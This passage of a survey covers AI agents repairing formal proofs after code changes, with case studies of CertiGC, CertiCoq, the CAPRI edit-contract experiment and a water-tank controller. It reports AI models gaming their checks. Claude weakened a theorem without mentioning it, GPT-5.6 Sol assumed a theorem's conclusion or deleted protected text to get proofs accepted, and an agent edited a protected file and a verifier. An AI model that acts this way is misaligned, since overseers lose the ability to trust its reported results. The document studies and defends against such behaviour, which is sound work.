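| Name the result before returning it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b | 18.2% | 54.5% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | 66.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| All changes | 47.9% | 59.3% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

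The totals overstate how well the proofs withstand changes, because 180 of the 458 variants only name the result, which never breaks a proof. Without those variants, the overall rates fall to 11.5% for the human proofs and between 32.0% and 43.8% for the models. The row for swapped operands covers mostly simple programs, because Lean's automatic check confirmed only 50 of the 122 swaps and usually failed on recursive functions.

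One of the tasks, `lastDigit`, shows how a helper function causes trouble. In outline, the refactored program looks like this:

```
def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

The human proof replaces `lastDigit` with its definition. This used to expose the arithmetic but now exposes only a call to `helper`, and Lean reports that the tactic `simp` made no progress. The DeepSeek model's proof still works because it relies on an equation stating that the function call equals the original body, `n % 10`. Lean can confirm this equation by computation, evaluating `helper` in the process.

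After code was moved into a helper, the models' proofs with an explicit equation of this kind still checked in all six tasks where they occurred, while other proofs did so in only six of 31. But such an equation depends on the program's text. After operands were swapped or conditions negated, proofs with one checked in none of three tasks, while proofs that relied on `simp` checked in 17 of 19. These numbers are small, and Mandiga and Li defined the categories after seeing the results, but neither style of proof survived every kind of change.

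On tasks that both people and a given model had proved, the model's proofs still checked more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points. This is weak evidence that AI writes sturdier proofs than people do. The human proofs in VERINA were written to check the benchmark's quality, with no attempt to make them last, and 45 of the 46 begin by unfolding the function. The shared tasks are also very simple, typically with one line of code and no recursion.

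Model proofs survived unchanged more often than human proofs, but human proofs did better once small repairs were allowed. When code is moved into a helper, adding the helper's name to a command already in the proof, such as `simp`, is often enough to fix the proof. Mandiga and Li tried this on nearly all the proofs that had failed, and it fixed 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model proofs. Counting the proofs that never broke, the success rate was 95% for human proofs (54 of 57 cases) and 73% for model proofs (80 of 110). The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different tasks, but the human proofs seem to have broken more often and in simpler ways.

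For more than half of the tasks where the same model wrote several valid proofs, some of the proofs survived a change that broke others. A team that generates several proofs anyway could test them on a few refactorings and keep the one that breaks least often. But all of these results come from fairly small models and local edits. RefactorProof doesn't include changes that introduce new algorithms or data types, which are probably much harder to handle.

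### Few tests use real changes

Artificial changes, like the deliberately broken proofs in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, are easy to produce in bulk but may not resemble the changes people make to their code. For *Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models* (2023), Reichel, Henderson and colleagues instead collected real changes from the Git histories of open-source Rocq projects and matched the old and new versions of each definition and proof. This took a lot of work, partly because the existing tools had gaps. The first public sample, the *PRISM Proof Repair Dataset* (2023), contains only about 200 unique changes, although more were planned.

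Reichel (2024) trained language models to repair proofs broken by changes outside them and built a tool that uses these models, as described in *Neural approaches to theorem search & proof repair*. Kaliszyk and colleagues plan to mine the 2023 dataset for common repair patterns. But few results on real changes have been published, and there seems to be no established benchmark for how well current models handle them.

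Lean Pool's maintenance record is the closest thing to large-scale evidence. Its agents have taken the archive through six upgrades, which caused 321 project failures in total. Ilin reports that the latest upgrade needed further repairs after the agents' first pass, but that the whole archive eventually compiled again. Theorems normally stay true through such upgrades and the old proofs need only adjustment, so the record is a poor guide to how well agents would repair proofs when a program's behaviour changes.

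## Repairing the proof of a garbage collector with a coding agent

CertiGC is a garbage collector written in C and verified in Rocq. Its proof relied on an assumption that became false when the developers let programs modify existing data. In spring 2026, Shengyi Wang of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute repaired the proof using OpenAI's coding agent Codex under close supervision. Wang described the work that June in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*.

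### Why the collector could skip old objects

A running program keeps its data in objects that point to one another. A garbage collector finds the objects that the program can still reach from its variables (the roots) and frees the memory used by the rest. CertiGC sorts objects by age into generations, with the newest in generation 0. Most objects become useless soon after they are created, so CertiGC usually collects only the young ones. It copies the reachable objects from generation 0 into generation 1, redirects the pointers to them, and then reuses all of generation 0's memory.

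This saves time only if the collector doesn't have to search the old generations for pointers into generation 0. In the first version of CertiGC it didn't have to, because programs could not change an object after creating it. A new object could only point to objects that already existed, so every pointer led to the same generation or an older one, and the proof used this as an invariant.

Many languages do let programs change existing objects. Suppose a program takes an object x in generation 2 and sets its field k to point to y, a new object in generation 0. The collector follows only the roots and the fields of objects it has just copied, and x is not one of those objects. If nothing else points to y, the collector will miss y and reuse its memory while x still points there.

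The usual remedy is a remembered set, a list of fields that may contain such pointers. Whenever the program stores a pointer in a field of an existing object, it also adds the field's address to the list. The collector treats the listed fields as extra roots, so it finds y through field k of x. The new invariant allows pointers from older to younger objects as long as the fields that hold them are in the remembered set.

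In CertiGC each generation has its own remembered set. Wang, Stark and Appel (2026), in *Verification of a Generational Garbage Collector*, state the invariant for a field e of an object in generation s that points into generation d. With R₀, R₁ and so on for the remembered sets, it requires at the start of a collection that

$$s > d \;\rightarrow\; \exists k.\;\; 0 \le k \le d \;\wedge\; e \in R_k$$

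k has a range because new entries always go into R₀ first. If y were in generation 1, the entry would start in R₀ and move to R₁ when the collector processed generation 0, in time for the collection of generation 1. The stricter invariant described in the June report, which requires the entry to be in generation d's set already, would be false immediately after such an update.

### The agent's loop

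By April 2026, the developers had added the remembered sets to the C code and verified the function that processes them. The proof for its four-line loop took 452 lines. Wang and colleagues also found a bug there that testing had missed, in which the collector stored the wrong address when it moved an entry to the next set. The proofs that depended on the old invariant still needed to be repaired.

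Codex could read the project's files, edit them and run commands. In a typical round, it looked at a failing proof, searched for related lemmas, and edited a small part of the file or proposed a new lemma. It then rebuilt only the file concerned, for example with this command:

```
make CertiGC/gc_correct.vo
```

When Rocq reported an error, Codex read it and revised the proof. A separate tool let Codex open a proof at any point, see the remaining goals and try several tactics before editing the file. The model in Paraskevopoulou's compiler project lacked such access. Wang found that the tool shortened the cycle of checking and revising but did not measure by how much.

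Much of the work was proving that a property still holds after an operation, such as adding an empty generation or processing one more entry in a remembered set. These proofs are tedious for people, but an agent can keep trying variants until Rocq accepts one.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the same loop in 2025, when it was less productive. A researcher used Claude Code to formalise an old paper about concurrent programs in Lean, acting as a project manager and writing almost no Lean by hand. The agent got about halfway through the plan, with 2,535 lines of Lean, but the researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The agent often got stuck after changes that affected much of the project, such as redefining a core type. The most serious mistakes were conceptual and caused no build error. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into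 comments and later relied on those comments. The loop works well for mistakes that produce an error message, but other mistakes can go unnoticed for many rounds.

### Three proofs to repair

CertiGC's proof has two layers. The first shows that the C code performs an abstract operation on a graph of objects, and the second shows that this operation preserves everything the program can reach. Wang had Codex repair the first layer before the second, so that the main theorem would be about an operation the code performs.

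The C function that collects a single generation now processes the remembered set, follows the roots, and then scans the copied objects. Codex's first task was to prove that these steps together still implement the abstract operation.

The second task was the outer loop, which collects one generation after another until enough space is free. After each collection, the loop empties that generation's remembered set. The proof therefore has to show that every remaining pointer from an older to a younger object still has an entry somewhere.

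The third task was the main theorem, which states that the objects reachable from the roots form the same graph before and after a collection, although their addresses may change. Since the collector also follows the remembered fields, the proof first treats the objects they point to as additional roots. It shows that the collector preserves everything reachable from this longer list, then narrows the result to the ordinary roots. Rocq accepted the proof on April 29, a week after Codex started.

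Codex suggested the new invariant and wrote its first definition in Rocq. Wang then had to judge whether it was the right condition for this collector. Codex could add lemmas freely, but it had to discuss any change to a definition, and it could not add a precondition to a specification without evidence that the program needed it. Wang also kept the remembered sets out of the theorem's conclusion, because they are internal to the collector and irrelevant to the programs that use it.

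### A leftover condition

On May 1, Wang's audit compared the specification of the C code with the assumptions of the main theorem. The old invariant was still a precondition for running the collector, and from there it had passed into the loop invariant and the conditions for collecting each generation. Rocq had accepted every proof, but the part about the C code applied only if no older object pointed to a younger one, so it excluded the situation the extension was meant to handle.

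This condition came from the original proof, not from Codex. But Codex had worked with it in place for days, even though it had proposed the better invariant. The loop could not expose the problem, because a theorem with an unnecessarily strong assumption is still valid. The repaired specification requires the new invariant instead.

An earlier CertiGC proof, written without AI, had a similar flaw. The collector distinguishes pointers from numbers by checking whether the stored value is even, so it must not examine the contents of text strings. One part of the code did examine them, but the proof still succeeded because the specification only allowed strings in which every eighth byte was odd. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers discovered this when they tried to verify a program that used the collector and found the specification too weak. Without using AI, people then revised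 the specification for such programs.

### What the interaction statistics measure

The logs of the Codex sessions show how closely Wang supervised the work. Added up by stage, the daily figures are:

| Dates (2026) | Main work | Prompts from Wang | Tool calls by Codex | Active hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 22–27 | Proofs about the C code | 126 | 4,840 | 21.4 |
| April 28–29 | Main theorem | 155 | 5,775 | 23.6 |
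| April 30–May 3 | Audit, clean-up and merging | 134 | 2,690 | 14.2 |
| Total | | 415 | 13,305 | 59.3 |

Nearly a third of the prompts came after the day Rocq accepted the main theorem. After that, Codex made about 20 tool calls per prompt, down from 37 or 38. It therefore needed more direction once the remaining questions were about what the specification should require.

Wang warns against adding up the more detailed categories in the logs, because they overlap. A single `make` command, for instance, can count as a shell command, a build and a proof check. The Git history shows 13,340 added and 3,557 deleted lines for these days, but not which of these changes Codex made. The active hours include every pause of up to 30 minutes, so they don't measure Wang's working time. The figures therefore can't show how much labour Codex saved.

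### Adapting the proof of a compiler

Wang got the idea for the project from Paraskevopoulou, who had used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to verify part of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq programs. This part gives every intermediate result a name, so f (g x) becomes "let y = g x in f y". Experts had already spent several months proving a closely related transformation correct, and Claude could use their proof as a template. Claude produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, compared with 5,300 lines in the experts' proof.

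Following the template helped Claude a great deal. Claude first tried to complete an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines and stalled. When Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the template, it worked through most of the 13 cases of the main theorem well, sometimes for hours without help. But it struggled with the file that most resembled its counterpart in the template. It copied the template's proof wholesale and tried to fix the errors one by one, until Paraskevopoulou corrected two tactics by hand.

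Claude also weakened a theorem. The original proof covered programs that run forever, using a method that requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source program. The new transformation can shorten a program, for example from three steps to two, so the method fails. Claude removed the step requirement from the theorem without mentioning it. Paraskevopoulou discovered this while working on the top-level theorem, and the finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

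In the compiler project, the old proof's strategy still worked and Claude had to fill in new details. In CertiGC, the central assumption had become false, so Wang and Codex first had to find a replacement. The reported times don't show which job was harder, because they were measured differently and neither project recorded how long the human expert worked. The compiler project's 96 hours are the period over which Claude's work was saved, while CertiGC's 59.3 hours leave out long breaks. The CertiGC sessions spanned 266 hours from first to last.

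### From supervised to unsupervised repair

The two projects show that an agent can do most of the detailed work on a large proof under an expert's direction. They don't establish a success rate, since each is a single project and neither includes a run without the expert. There is also reason to doubt that Codex would have succeeded alone. If its only instruction had been to get the main theorem accepted, it could have stopped on April 29, with the old condition still in the specification.

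*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed without help. Its benchmark uses Verus, in which programmers add specifications and proof hints to Rust code and an automatic solver tries to prove the resulting formulas. An agent therefore has to supply hints, such as how an operation changes the program's abstract state, rather than write a proof tactic by tactic as in Rocq.

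Ribeiro and colleagues took verified concurrent programs, in which several threads share data, and deleted some of the hints. Four coding agents running GPT-5.6 Luna had 20 minutes per task to restore them without changing the code or the specifications:

| Task | Number of tasks | Solved, depending on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One gap, usually in a single function | 75 | 56–64 (75–85%) |
| All selected gaps in a module | 17 | 5–8 (29–47%) |

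They conclude that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one. But the number of gaps may explain most of the drop. A module has about four gaps on average, and an agent with an independent 80% chance of filling each would fill all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The time limit probably matters too. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 83% and 100% of the tasks from each of eight Verus projects, but it averaged 23 minutes per task in one project and 32 in another.

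These rates are weak evidence of how well an agent would do in a case like CertiGC. In *VerusWeave* the code still meets its specification and a working proof is known to exist, so the agent never has to decide whether an old assumption is still true.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, tested proof repair after real changes. They used Safe, a digital wallet that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. An agent with GPT-6 Astra had taken about 18 hours to prove in Lean that the compiled program behaves as a readable specification prescribes. They then moved the source code back to an earlier version from its Git history and forward again in three steps, and had the agent repair the proof each time. Each of the four repairs took a single prompt and between 39 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes. Repairing the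 proof after a change to the compiler's optimisation setting took 28 minutes.

Switching to a different compilation method took 11 hours and 14 prompts, because much of the compiled code was new. In seven of the prompts, people approved changes to the specification and a new condition in the theorem. As with CertiGC, the agent needed people mainly when the statement being proved had to change. The results come from one program and small source changes, and most of the thousands of edited proof lines only updated the positions of instructions.

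Martin Rinard's *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* went furthest without supervision. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 repaired every defect that random tests exposed in Axon, a compiler verified in Lean, and were told to preserve its main correctness theorems. Each of Axon's optimisations produces a certificate for every program it changes, instead of having its own correctness proof, and a verified checker rejects the change if the certificate is inadequate. In one series of tests the agents made 13 repairs, seven of which changed the checker and therefore its proof. The largest repair took 79 minutes and added 196 lines of proof.

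Another repair concerned an optimisation that moved calculations out of loops correctly but sometimes produced a wrong certificate. The agent made the compiler skip the optimisation in those cases. This stopped the rejections and kept the theorems intact, but the compiled programs were no faster than before. Rinard considers this a reasonable engineering decision because a better repair would have required more work on the checker and its proofs.

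## An experiment on keeping proof repairs within permitted limits

Claude weakened a theorem without saying so, which Paraskevopoulou considered the most concerning behaviour in the compiler project. CAPRI, a repair tool for Isabelle, checks for such changes automatically. In August 2026, Woodcock and colleagues published an experiment in which a language model used CAPRI to repair proofs under written limits on what it could edit. Isabelle accepted the final result of 144 runs, but in six of these the model had changed text outside the limits.

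### A theorem that assumes its own conclusion

In the clearest of the six cases, the theorem stated that renaming preserves a property called healthiness refinement. The model had permission to change only the proof, but it added the theorem's conclusion to the assumptions instead. Applied to n + 0 = n, in Isabelle's notation, the trick looks like this:

```
lemma add_zero:
  assumes "n + 0 = (n::nat)"
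  shows "n + 0 = n"
  by (rule assms)
```

Isabelle correctly accepts this lemma, because it only states that n + 0 = n if n + 0 = n. But the lemma is useless, since applying it requires first proving n + 0 = n in some other way. A search for commands that skip a proof would also find nothing wrong.

A model can get Isabelle to accept the project by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or deleting a neighbouring theorem that no longer checks. Woodcock and colleagues call these false successes because the model has not made the repair that the developer asked for.

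### Two conditions for accepting a repair

CAPRI accepts a repair only if it meets two conditions. With R for the original project, R′ for the repaired one and C for the edit contract, a file that lists what the model may change, the rule is

$$\text{Accept}(R, R', C) \;=\; \text{Build}(R') \,\wedge\, \text{Conforms}(R, R', C)$$

Build means that Isabelle accepts the repaired project. It depends on R′ alone, so even a perfect proof checker could not detect an unauthorised change. Conforms compares the two versions:

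$$\pi_C(R) = \pi_C(R') \;\wedge\; t_C \in \text{Decl}(R') \;\wedge\; \text{Cmd}(R') \cap F_C = \emptyset$$

Here π_C stands for all the text outside the editable region, which must be identical byte for byte. The theorem t_C must still exist, and the project must not contain any of the forbidden commands F_C. This is the contract for the renaming theorem, shortened and with comments added:

```
task_id: temporal-demo-rename
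isabelle:
  version: Isabelle2025-2     # exact version
  session: Temporal_Demo_...  # what must build
target:                       # must still exist
  declaration: ltl_closed_refinement_...
editable:                     # the rest is frozen
  - file: Demo_Temporal_UTP.thy
    region_start: "(* BEGIN ... *)"
    region_end: "(* END ... *)"
forbidden_constructs:         # no skipped proofs
  [sorry, oops, axiomatization, oracle]
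acceptance:
  session_build: true
  maximum_iterations: 4       # attempts per run
```

Two comments in the theory file (Isabelle's name for a source file) mark where the editable proof begins and ends. The added assumption in the example came before the opening comment, so the check rejected it. The check would also reject an extra blank line there. Woodcock and colleagues chose this strict rule because checking an exact boundary is easier than judging whether a change matters.

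Other tools set these limits differently. *DafnyPro* (2026), which checks programs written in the verification language Dafny, removes the proof annotations a model has added and requires the remaining program to match the original. *FormaTheoria* (2026) records a fingerprint of every Lean statement before an agent starts work, so the agent can add helper lemmas but can't alter the original statements. *ProofPatch* compares statements after Lean has processed them instead of as raw text.

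CAPRI's checker is part of the trusted base, and nobody has formally verified it. As a test, Woodcock and colleagues replaced a theorem with the statement `True`, which Isabelle proves immediately, and the checker rejected the change.

### Twelve failed proofs and five workflows

The experiment used twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle projects that Woodcock and colleagues maintain. One of the projects, SLEEC, formalises social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous agents. Six of the failures occurred during real development, and the researchers created the other six by removing the proof from a working theory. In every case they had a correct repair that changed only the proof, and they withheld that repair from the model.

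The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried each task three times in each of five workflows, which makes 180 runs. In four of the workflows it received the whole theory file and could propose edits anywhere in it, although the contract allowed changes only to the proof. In the fifth it received only the proof and could return only a new proof. The workflows also differed in the number of attempts and in whether the first request included Isabelle's error message:

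| What the model could edit | Attempts | Error message at first | Valid repairs, of 36 | False successes | Tasks solved, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole theory | 1 | no | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| Whole theory | 1 | yes | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Whole theory | up to 4 | yes | 31 | 3 | 11 |
| Whole theory | up to 4 | no | 32 | 3 | 11 |
| Proof only | up to 4 | yes | 29 | 0 | 10 |

Workflows that allowed several attempts returned the new error message to the model after each failure. Of the 180 runs, 138 ended with a valid repair and six with a false success. Another 31 ended without a proof but left the protected text intact, which the paper calls a safe failure. The remaining five ended with an unusable answer or with changes that violated the contract and failed to build.

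### What happened when the model could not find a proof

Six of the 144 accepted results (4.2%) were false successes, and all six came from the two workflows that combined several attempts with access to the whole theory. Of those workflows' 72 runs, 63 ended in a valid repair, six in a false success, and three in a safe failure. So when these workflows failed to produce a valid repair, the result usually looked like a success. Without the contract check, they would have scored 34 and 35 out of 36.

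The false successes also involved only two tasks, both from the Temporal UTP project. One was the renaming theorem, which no workflow ever proved. The results by task imply that at least four of the six runs these two workflows made on it ended in a false success. This suggests that a model is especially likely to change the problem when it has several attempts but can't find a legitimate proof, though two tasks are limited evidence.

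The six cases were probably not equally serious. In one, the model assumed the conclusion. In the other five, it deleted contract-protected text around the proof. CAPRI's byte-for-byte comparison can't distinguish deleting an important theorem from deleting a comment, and Woodcock and colleagues don't describe what was deleted in each case.

CAPRI ended a run as soon as Isabelle accepted a result, even one that broke the contract, because a later valid repair would have hidden the violation. A tool for everyday use could instead undo the forbidden edit and let the model continue. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a run in which an agent edited a protected file and the whole library then passed verification. An automatic check rejected the result and restored the file, and the same agent produced an acceptable version in the next round. In earlier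 setups of that project, the checks had also caught a weakened specification and an edited verifier.

### One attempt compared with four

Allowing up to four attempts raised the number of valid repairs from 22 to 31 out of 36 runs, and no run got worse. But the extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A single attempt had solved ten tasks, and the extra attempts added only one more. That task was a theorem about SLEEC's rules, which states that a rule with renamed events holds in a record of events exactly when the original rule holds in the record with the names translated back.

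The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the error messages from the benefit of trying again, but the single-attempt results allow a rough estimate. Three tasks succeeded in one run out of three. If that is their true chance of success, four independent attempts would solve each of them with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.80$$

For the two tasks that succeeded twice in three runs, the same calculation gives 0.99. Five tasks always succeeded and two never did. Adding these up gives about 28 valid repairs out of 36 from independent attempts alone, so retrying could explain about six of the nine extra repairs. This estimate is crude because each task had only three runs.

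Larger experiments in Lean also give little evidence that repairing a proof with error messages works better than starting afresh. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 had four attempts at each of 167 hard competition problems. It solved 45 when told only to write a correct proof, 40 when also shown an earlier failed proof with its error message, and 18 when shown the failed proof without the message. In the last case, it often copied the failed proof. The error message therefore made up for most of the harm done by showing the model its failed proof.

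Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, reach a more favourable conclusion about repair. They added it to a tree search in which a small model suggests single steps and a second model corrects the steps that Lean rejects. With five suggestions per proof state, allowing one correction per rejected step raised the share of theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5% and the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds. A search with eight suggestions and no corrections did slightly better in about the same time, proving 34.8% of theorems at an average of 201 seconds each.

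GPT-5.6 Sol may make better use of an error message than the much smaller models used in both Lean studies. In CAPRI, however, including the message in the first request made little difference. The model produced 24 valid repairs with the message and 22 without it when it had one attempt, and 31 with it and 32 without it when it had four.

### Letting the model edit only the proof

When the model could return only a proof, it committed no violations and produced 29 valid repairs, against 31 in the comparable workflow with the whole theory. The two workflows did equally well on eleven of the twelve tasks. They differed only on the SLEEC renaming theorem, which the model proved in two of three runs with the whole theory and in none with the proof alone.

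Permission to edit the rest of the file can't have caused this difference, because a valid repair leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Seeing the file may have helped, since the model in the restricted workflow received only the proof and the error message. If so, a tool could show the model the whole file and still let it change only the proof. However, when the researchers later gave a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, revised instructions and a list of the facts available in the theory, it made 18 valid repairs out of 36, the same number as before. This is evidence against the explanation. The two-run difference between the workflows could also be due to chance.

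The restricted workflow used about 13% more text than the comparable one. This may be partly because false successes ended some of the other workflow's runs early, while a model that can't change the theorem has to keep trying to prove it.

In a follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol made 33 valid repairs when given the proof-only restriction and two successful examples. Woodcock and colleagues treat this result only as a reason for another experiment, because they used a different provider for these runs and did not fix the analysis in advance.

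Developers can also apply such limits while training a model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs with proofs for automatic verifiers. They scored each submission by

$$s = \Omega - [\text{specification changed}] - 3\,[\text{proof faked}] + 2\,[\text{verified honestly}]$$

where Ω is the weighted share of the required conditions that the program meets, from 0 to 1, and each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and as 0 otherwise. A faked proof is one that tells the verifier to assume something it should have checked. A program that meets every condition of the original specification earns 1 + 2 = 3. If it passes only because the model weakened the specification, it earns at most 1 − 1 = 0, less than an honest attempt that meets half the conditions. The training therefore never rewards a model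 for changing the question.

Their largest model's success rate on unseen Dafny tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Most of this gain came from the credit for partial proofs. A reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for everything else brought the rate to only 71.0%.

### Why the real failures were harder

Across all five workflows, the model repaired the artificial failures in 80 of 90 runs and the real ones in 58 of 90. With one attempt and no error message, the results were close, at 12 of 18 runs for artificial failures and 10 of 18 for real ones. With up to four attempts, the model repaired the artificial failures in every run, but the real ones in only 11 to 14 of 18.

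The likely reason is how the tasks were chosen. Real failures come from the developers' unsuccessful proof attempts, which selects for difficult theorems. Artificial failures come from deleting working proofs, many of which are routine, and the surrounding theory already contains whatever the deleted proof needed. The human repair of the SLEEC theorem, by contrast, had to establish an additional equality before the simplifier could finish.

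But the model repaired three of the six real failures in every run, and most of the trouble came from the other three. Two of those are from Temporal UTP, so the difference may be due as much to that project as to the origin of the failures.

The sample is too small to establish how often models overstep their limits. The three runs on a task aren't independent evidence about proof repair in general. The researchers also wrote the projects, chose the tasks and built the tool. There could have been no false successes if two other tasks had replaced the Temporal UTP ones. The experiment shows that a capable model sometimes produces an accepted but unauthorised repair, and that comparing files, which takes little computation, detects it.

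### How a water-tank proof drifted

Many small edits can also change a project's meaning. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, describe a case from their own project to verify a controller for two connected water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one. The controller had to meet four requirements: neither tank overflows (S), the level settles within a set time after the target changes (B), it then stays near the target (K), and the system behaves acceptably for enough of the time (A).

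The project began with nine theories and ten unfinished proofs. The researchers worked on these with ChatGPT through 59 versions, 36 of which failed to build. The project grew to 16 theories, and Isabelle eventually accepted all of it without skipped proofs or added axioms. The researchers then compared the result with the original outline and found that 16 of its 100 definitions and theorems had changed in substance.

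The main theorem had changed most seriously. With P for acceptable parameters and T for a valid run of the controller, the intended and final versions were, in outline:

$$\text{intended: } P \wedge T \rightarrow S \wedge B \wedge K \wedge A$$

$$\text{final: } P \wedge B \wedge K \wedge A \rightarrow S \wedge B \wedge K \wedge A$$

The final version assumes three of the four requirements it is supposed to prove. The project still published it under the name `double_tank_end_to_end_assurance`, which suggests a proof of all four. A smaller edit replaced < with ≤ in the safety requirement, so a tank filled exactly to capacity now counted as safe, with no margin for measurement error.

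Some of the 16 changes were improvements. Four filled in definitions that the outline had left open, and four others, mostly to theorems, added assumptions that made the argument sounder but narrower. The researchers classified the changes themselves. They had also chosen which version to continue from at each stage, so their choices, as well as ChatGPT's output, allowed the drift.

They then rebuilt the project from the original nine theories, reusing mathematics from the larger version, and wrote a contract for each of the ten unfinished proofs. They had completed all ten proofs by the end of July 2026. When a proof needed more than a new script, they wrote a wider contract that named the additional files. The contract for the last step, for example, allowed edits to four files.

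The rebuilt main theorem derives the requirements from a definition of a valid run instead of assuming them directly, but this definition includes conditions on strict safety and tracking. Nobody has yet proved that the controller's actual runs meet these conditions, so part of the original problem remains in the definition. The contract check could not have flagged this, because the researchers had authorised the edit. They state the missing theorem and list it as the next task.

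### Changing the plan but not the goal

Another kind of limit lets the model change any lemma except the final theorem. Khrulev (2026) tested this in *BlueprintRepair* on Lean proofs organised as a blueprint, a network of lemmas that records which lemmas each proof uses.

Khrulev compared three ways for the model to change the proof file. With typed edits, the model chooses one of ten operations, such as weakening a false lemma, adding a missing link or splitting a lemma in two. With patches, it replaces selected passages of the file, and with full rewrites, it writes the whole file again.

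One task was to prove that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. The blueprint contained only this theorem, and Lean's basic tactics couldn't prove it. Using typed edits, the model split off two lemmas for a proof by induction. For n = 0 the number is 24. The next case follows from

$$4^{n+2} + 20 = 4\,(4^{n+1} + 20) - 60$$

since 12 divides both terms on the right. The model needed five operations, including one that the program refused because it contained a forbidden proof command.

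The full test had 142 blueprints for competition problems, most with a deliberately introduced fault. These are the results for two models:

| | Typed edits | Patches | Full rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | | | |
| Solved | 104 | 109 | 104 |
| Solved within 10,000 tokens each | 103 | 90 | 87 |
| Relative cost per solved task | 1 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| **Qwen3.6-Flash** | | | |
| Solved | 84 | 88 | 84 |
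| Solved within 10,000 tokens each | 81 | 61 | 45 |
| Relative cost per solved task | 1 | 2.32 | 3.17 |

Tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure a model's output. The differences in the number of tasks solved could be due to chance, but typed edits clearly used fewer tokens with both models. They also did not rule out any known repair. With patches, DeepSeek solved 11 tasks that it had not solved with typed edits, and Khrulev reproduced all 11 repairs by hand using the ten operations.

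All three methods protected the final theorem, but at different points. The program rejected three typed edits to the theorem without applying them. With full rewrites, DeepSeek returned 12 files without the original theorem, and a later check rejected them.

The blueprints had at most eight lemmas, and each model tried each task once per method. In a large verification project, faults are harder to locate and a repair may involve many files, so the savings could be quite different.

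### When the statement has to change

CAPRI's results don't measure how much a strict limit hinders repair, because every task had a known repair that changed only the proof. In practice, repairs often require other changes. The Rocq users in Ringer's study usually changed something above a broken proof. A proof-only contract would have prevented anyone from replacing CertiGC's outdated invariant or removing the leftover condition that Wang's audit found.

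Woodcock and colleagues recommend the proof-only limit as a default. If a repair needs a new lemma, import or definition, the developer should write a wider contract that names the change. *ProofLoom* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, has a similar procedure. Ordinary proof work can't change protected statements. To change one, the system must record the reason, the supporting passage in the source and the other proofs that need checking again. This takes time, and a person who has to approve many such requests may stop reading them carefully.

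*Event-B Agent* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It builds formal models of systems from requirements in ordinary language and can revise a model and its proofs together at every step. This makes sense early in a design, when a failed proof may reveal that the model is wrong. But the proofs then show only that each version of the model is consistent with its own stated properties. In the water-tank project, Isabelle confirmed this consistency at every stable version while the main theorem lost most of its content.

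## Claude's no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In the water-tank project, both the model and the researchers could edit the main theorem. One safeguard against the theorem drifting is to have a program generate it from existing material. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem did this in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

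The theorems came from fuzz tests that the libraries already had. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Claude proved that the test programs don't crash on any input below 64 MB.

### Translating a textbook from Rocq to Lean

An earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, had already used mechanically generated specifications. AI agents translated the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, into Lean and proved each translation faithful. Theorem wrote a program, rocq-dove, that derives from any Rocq source the condition a faithful translation must meet, so nobody had to write that condition by hand for each statement.

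An agent first writes the Lean version. Another tool converts it back into Rocq, because the condition compares two Rocq terms. The agent then proves that the converted version is equivalent to the original. Finally, a grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the prescribed theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions.

For data types, "equivalent" means reversibly convertible, as it did for PUMPKIN Pi. This definition is too weak for theorems because it makes any two true statements equivalent, so a model could translate "this compiler is correct" as `True` and pass the check. rocq-dove also requires the parts of a statement to match those of its translation. Under this rule, 2 = 2 is not a translation of 1 = 1, although both are true.

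The agents translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that proving all the translations correct by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, which gives a speed-up of over 350 times. But the 15 hours cover only the six solutions, not the work of building rocq-dove, so the saving on this one book was smaller. The ratio would improve if Theorem reused the tool on other Rocq code.

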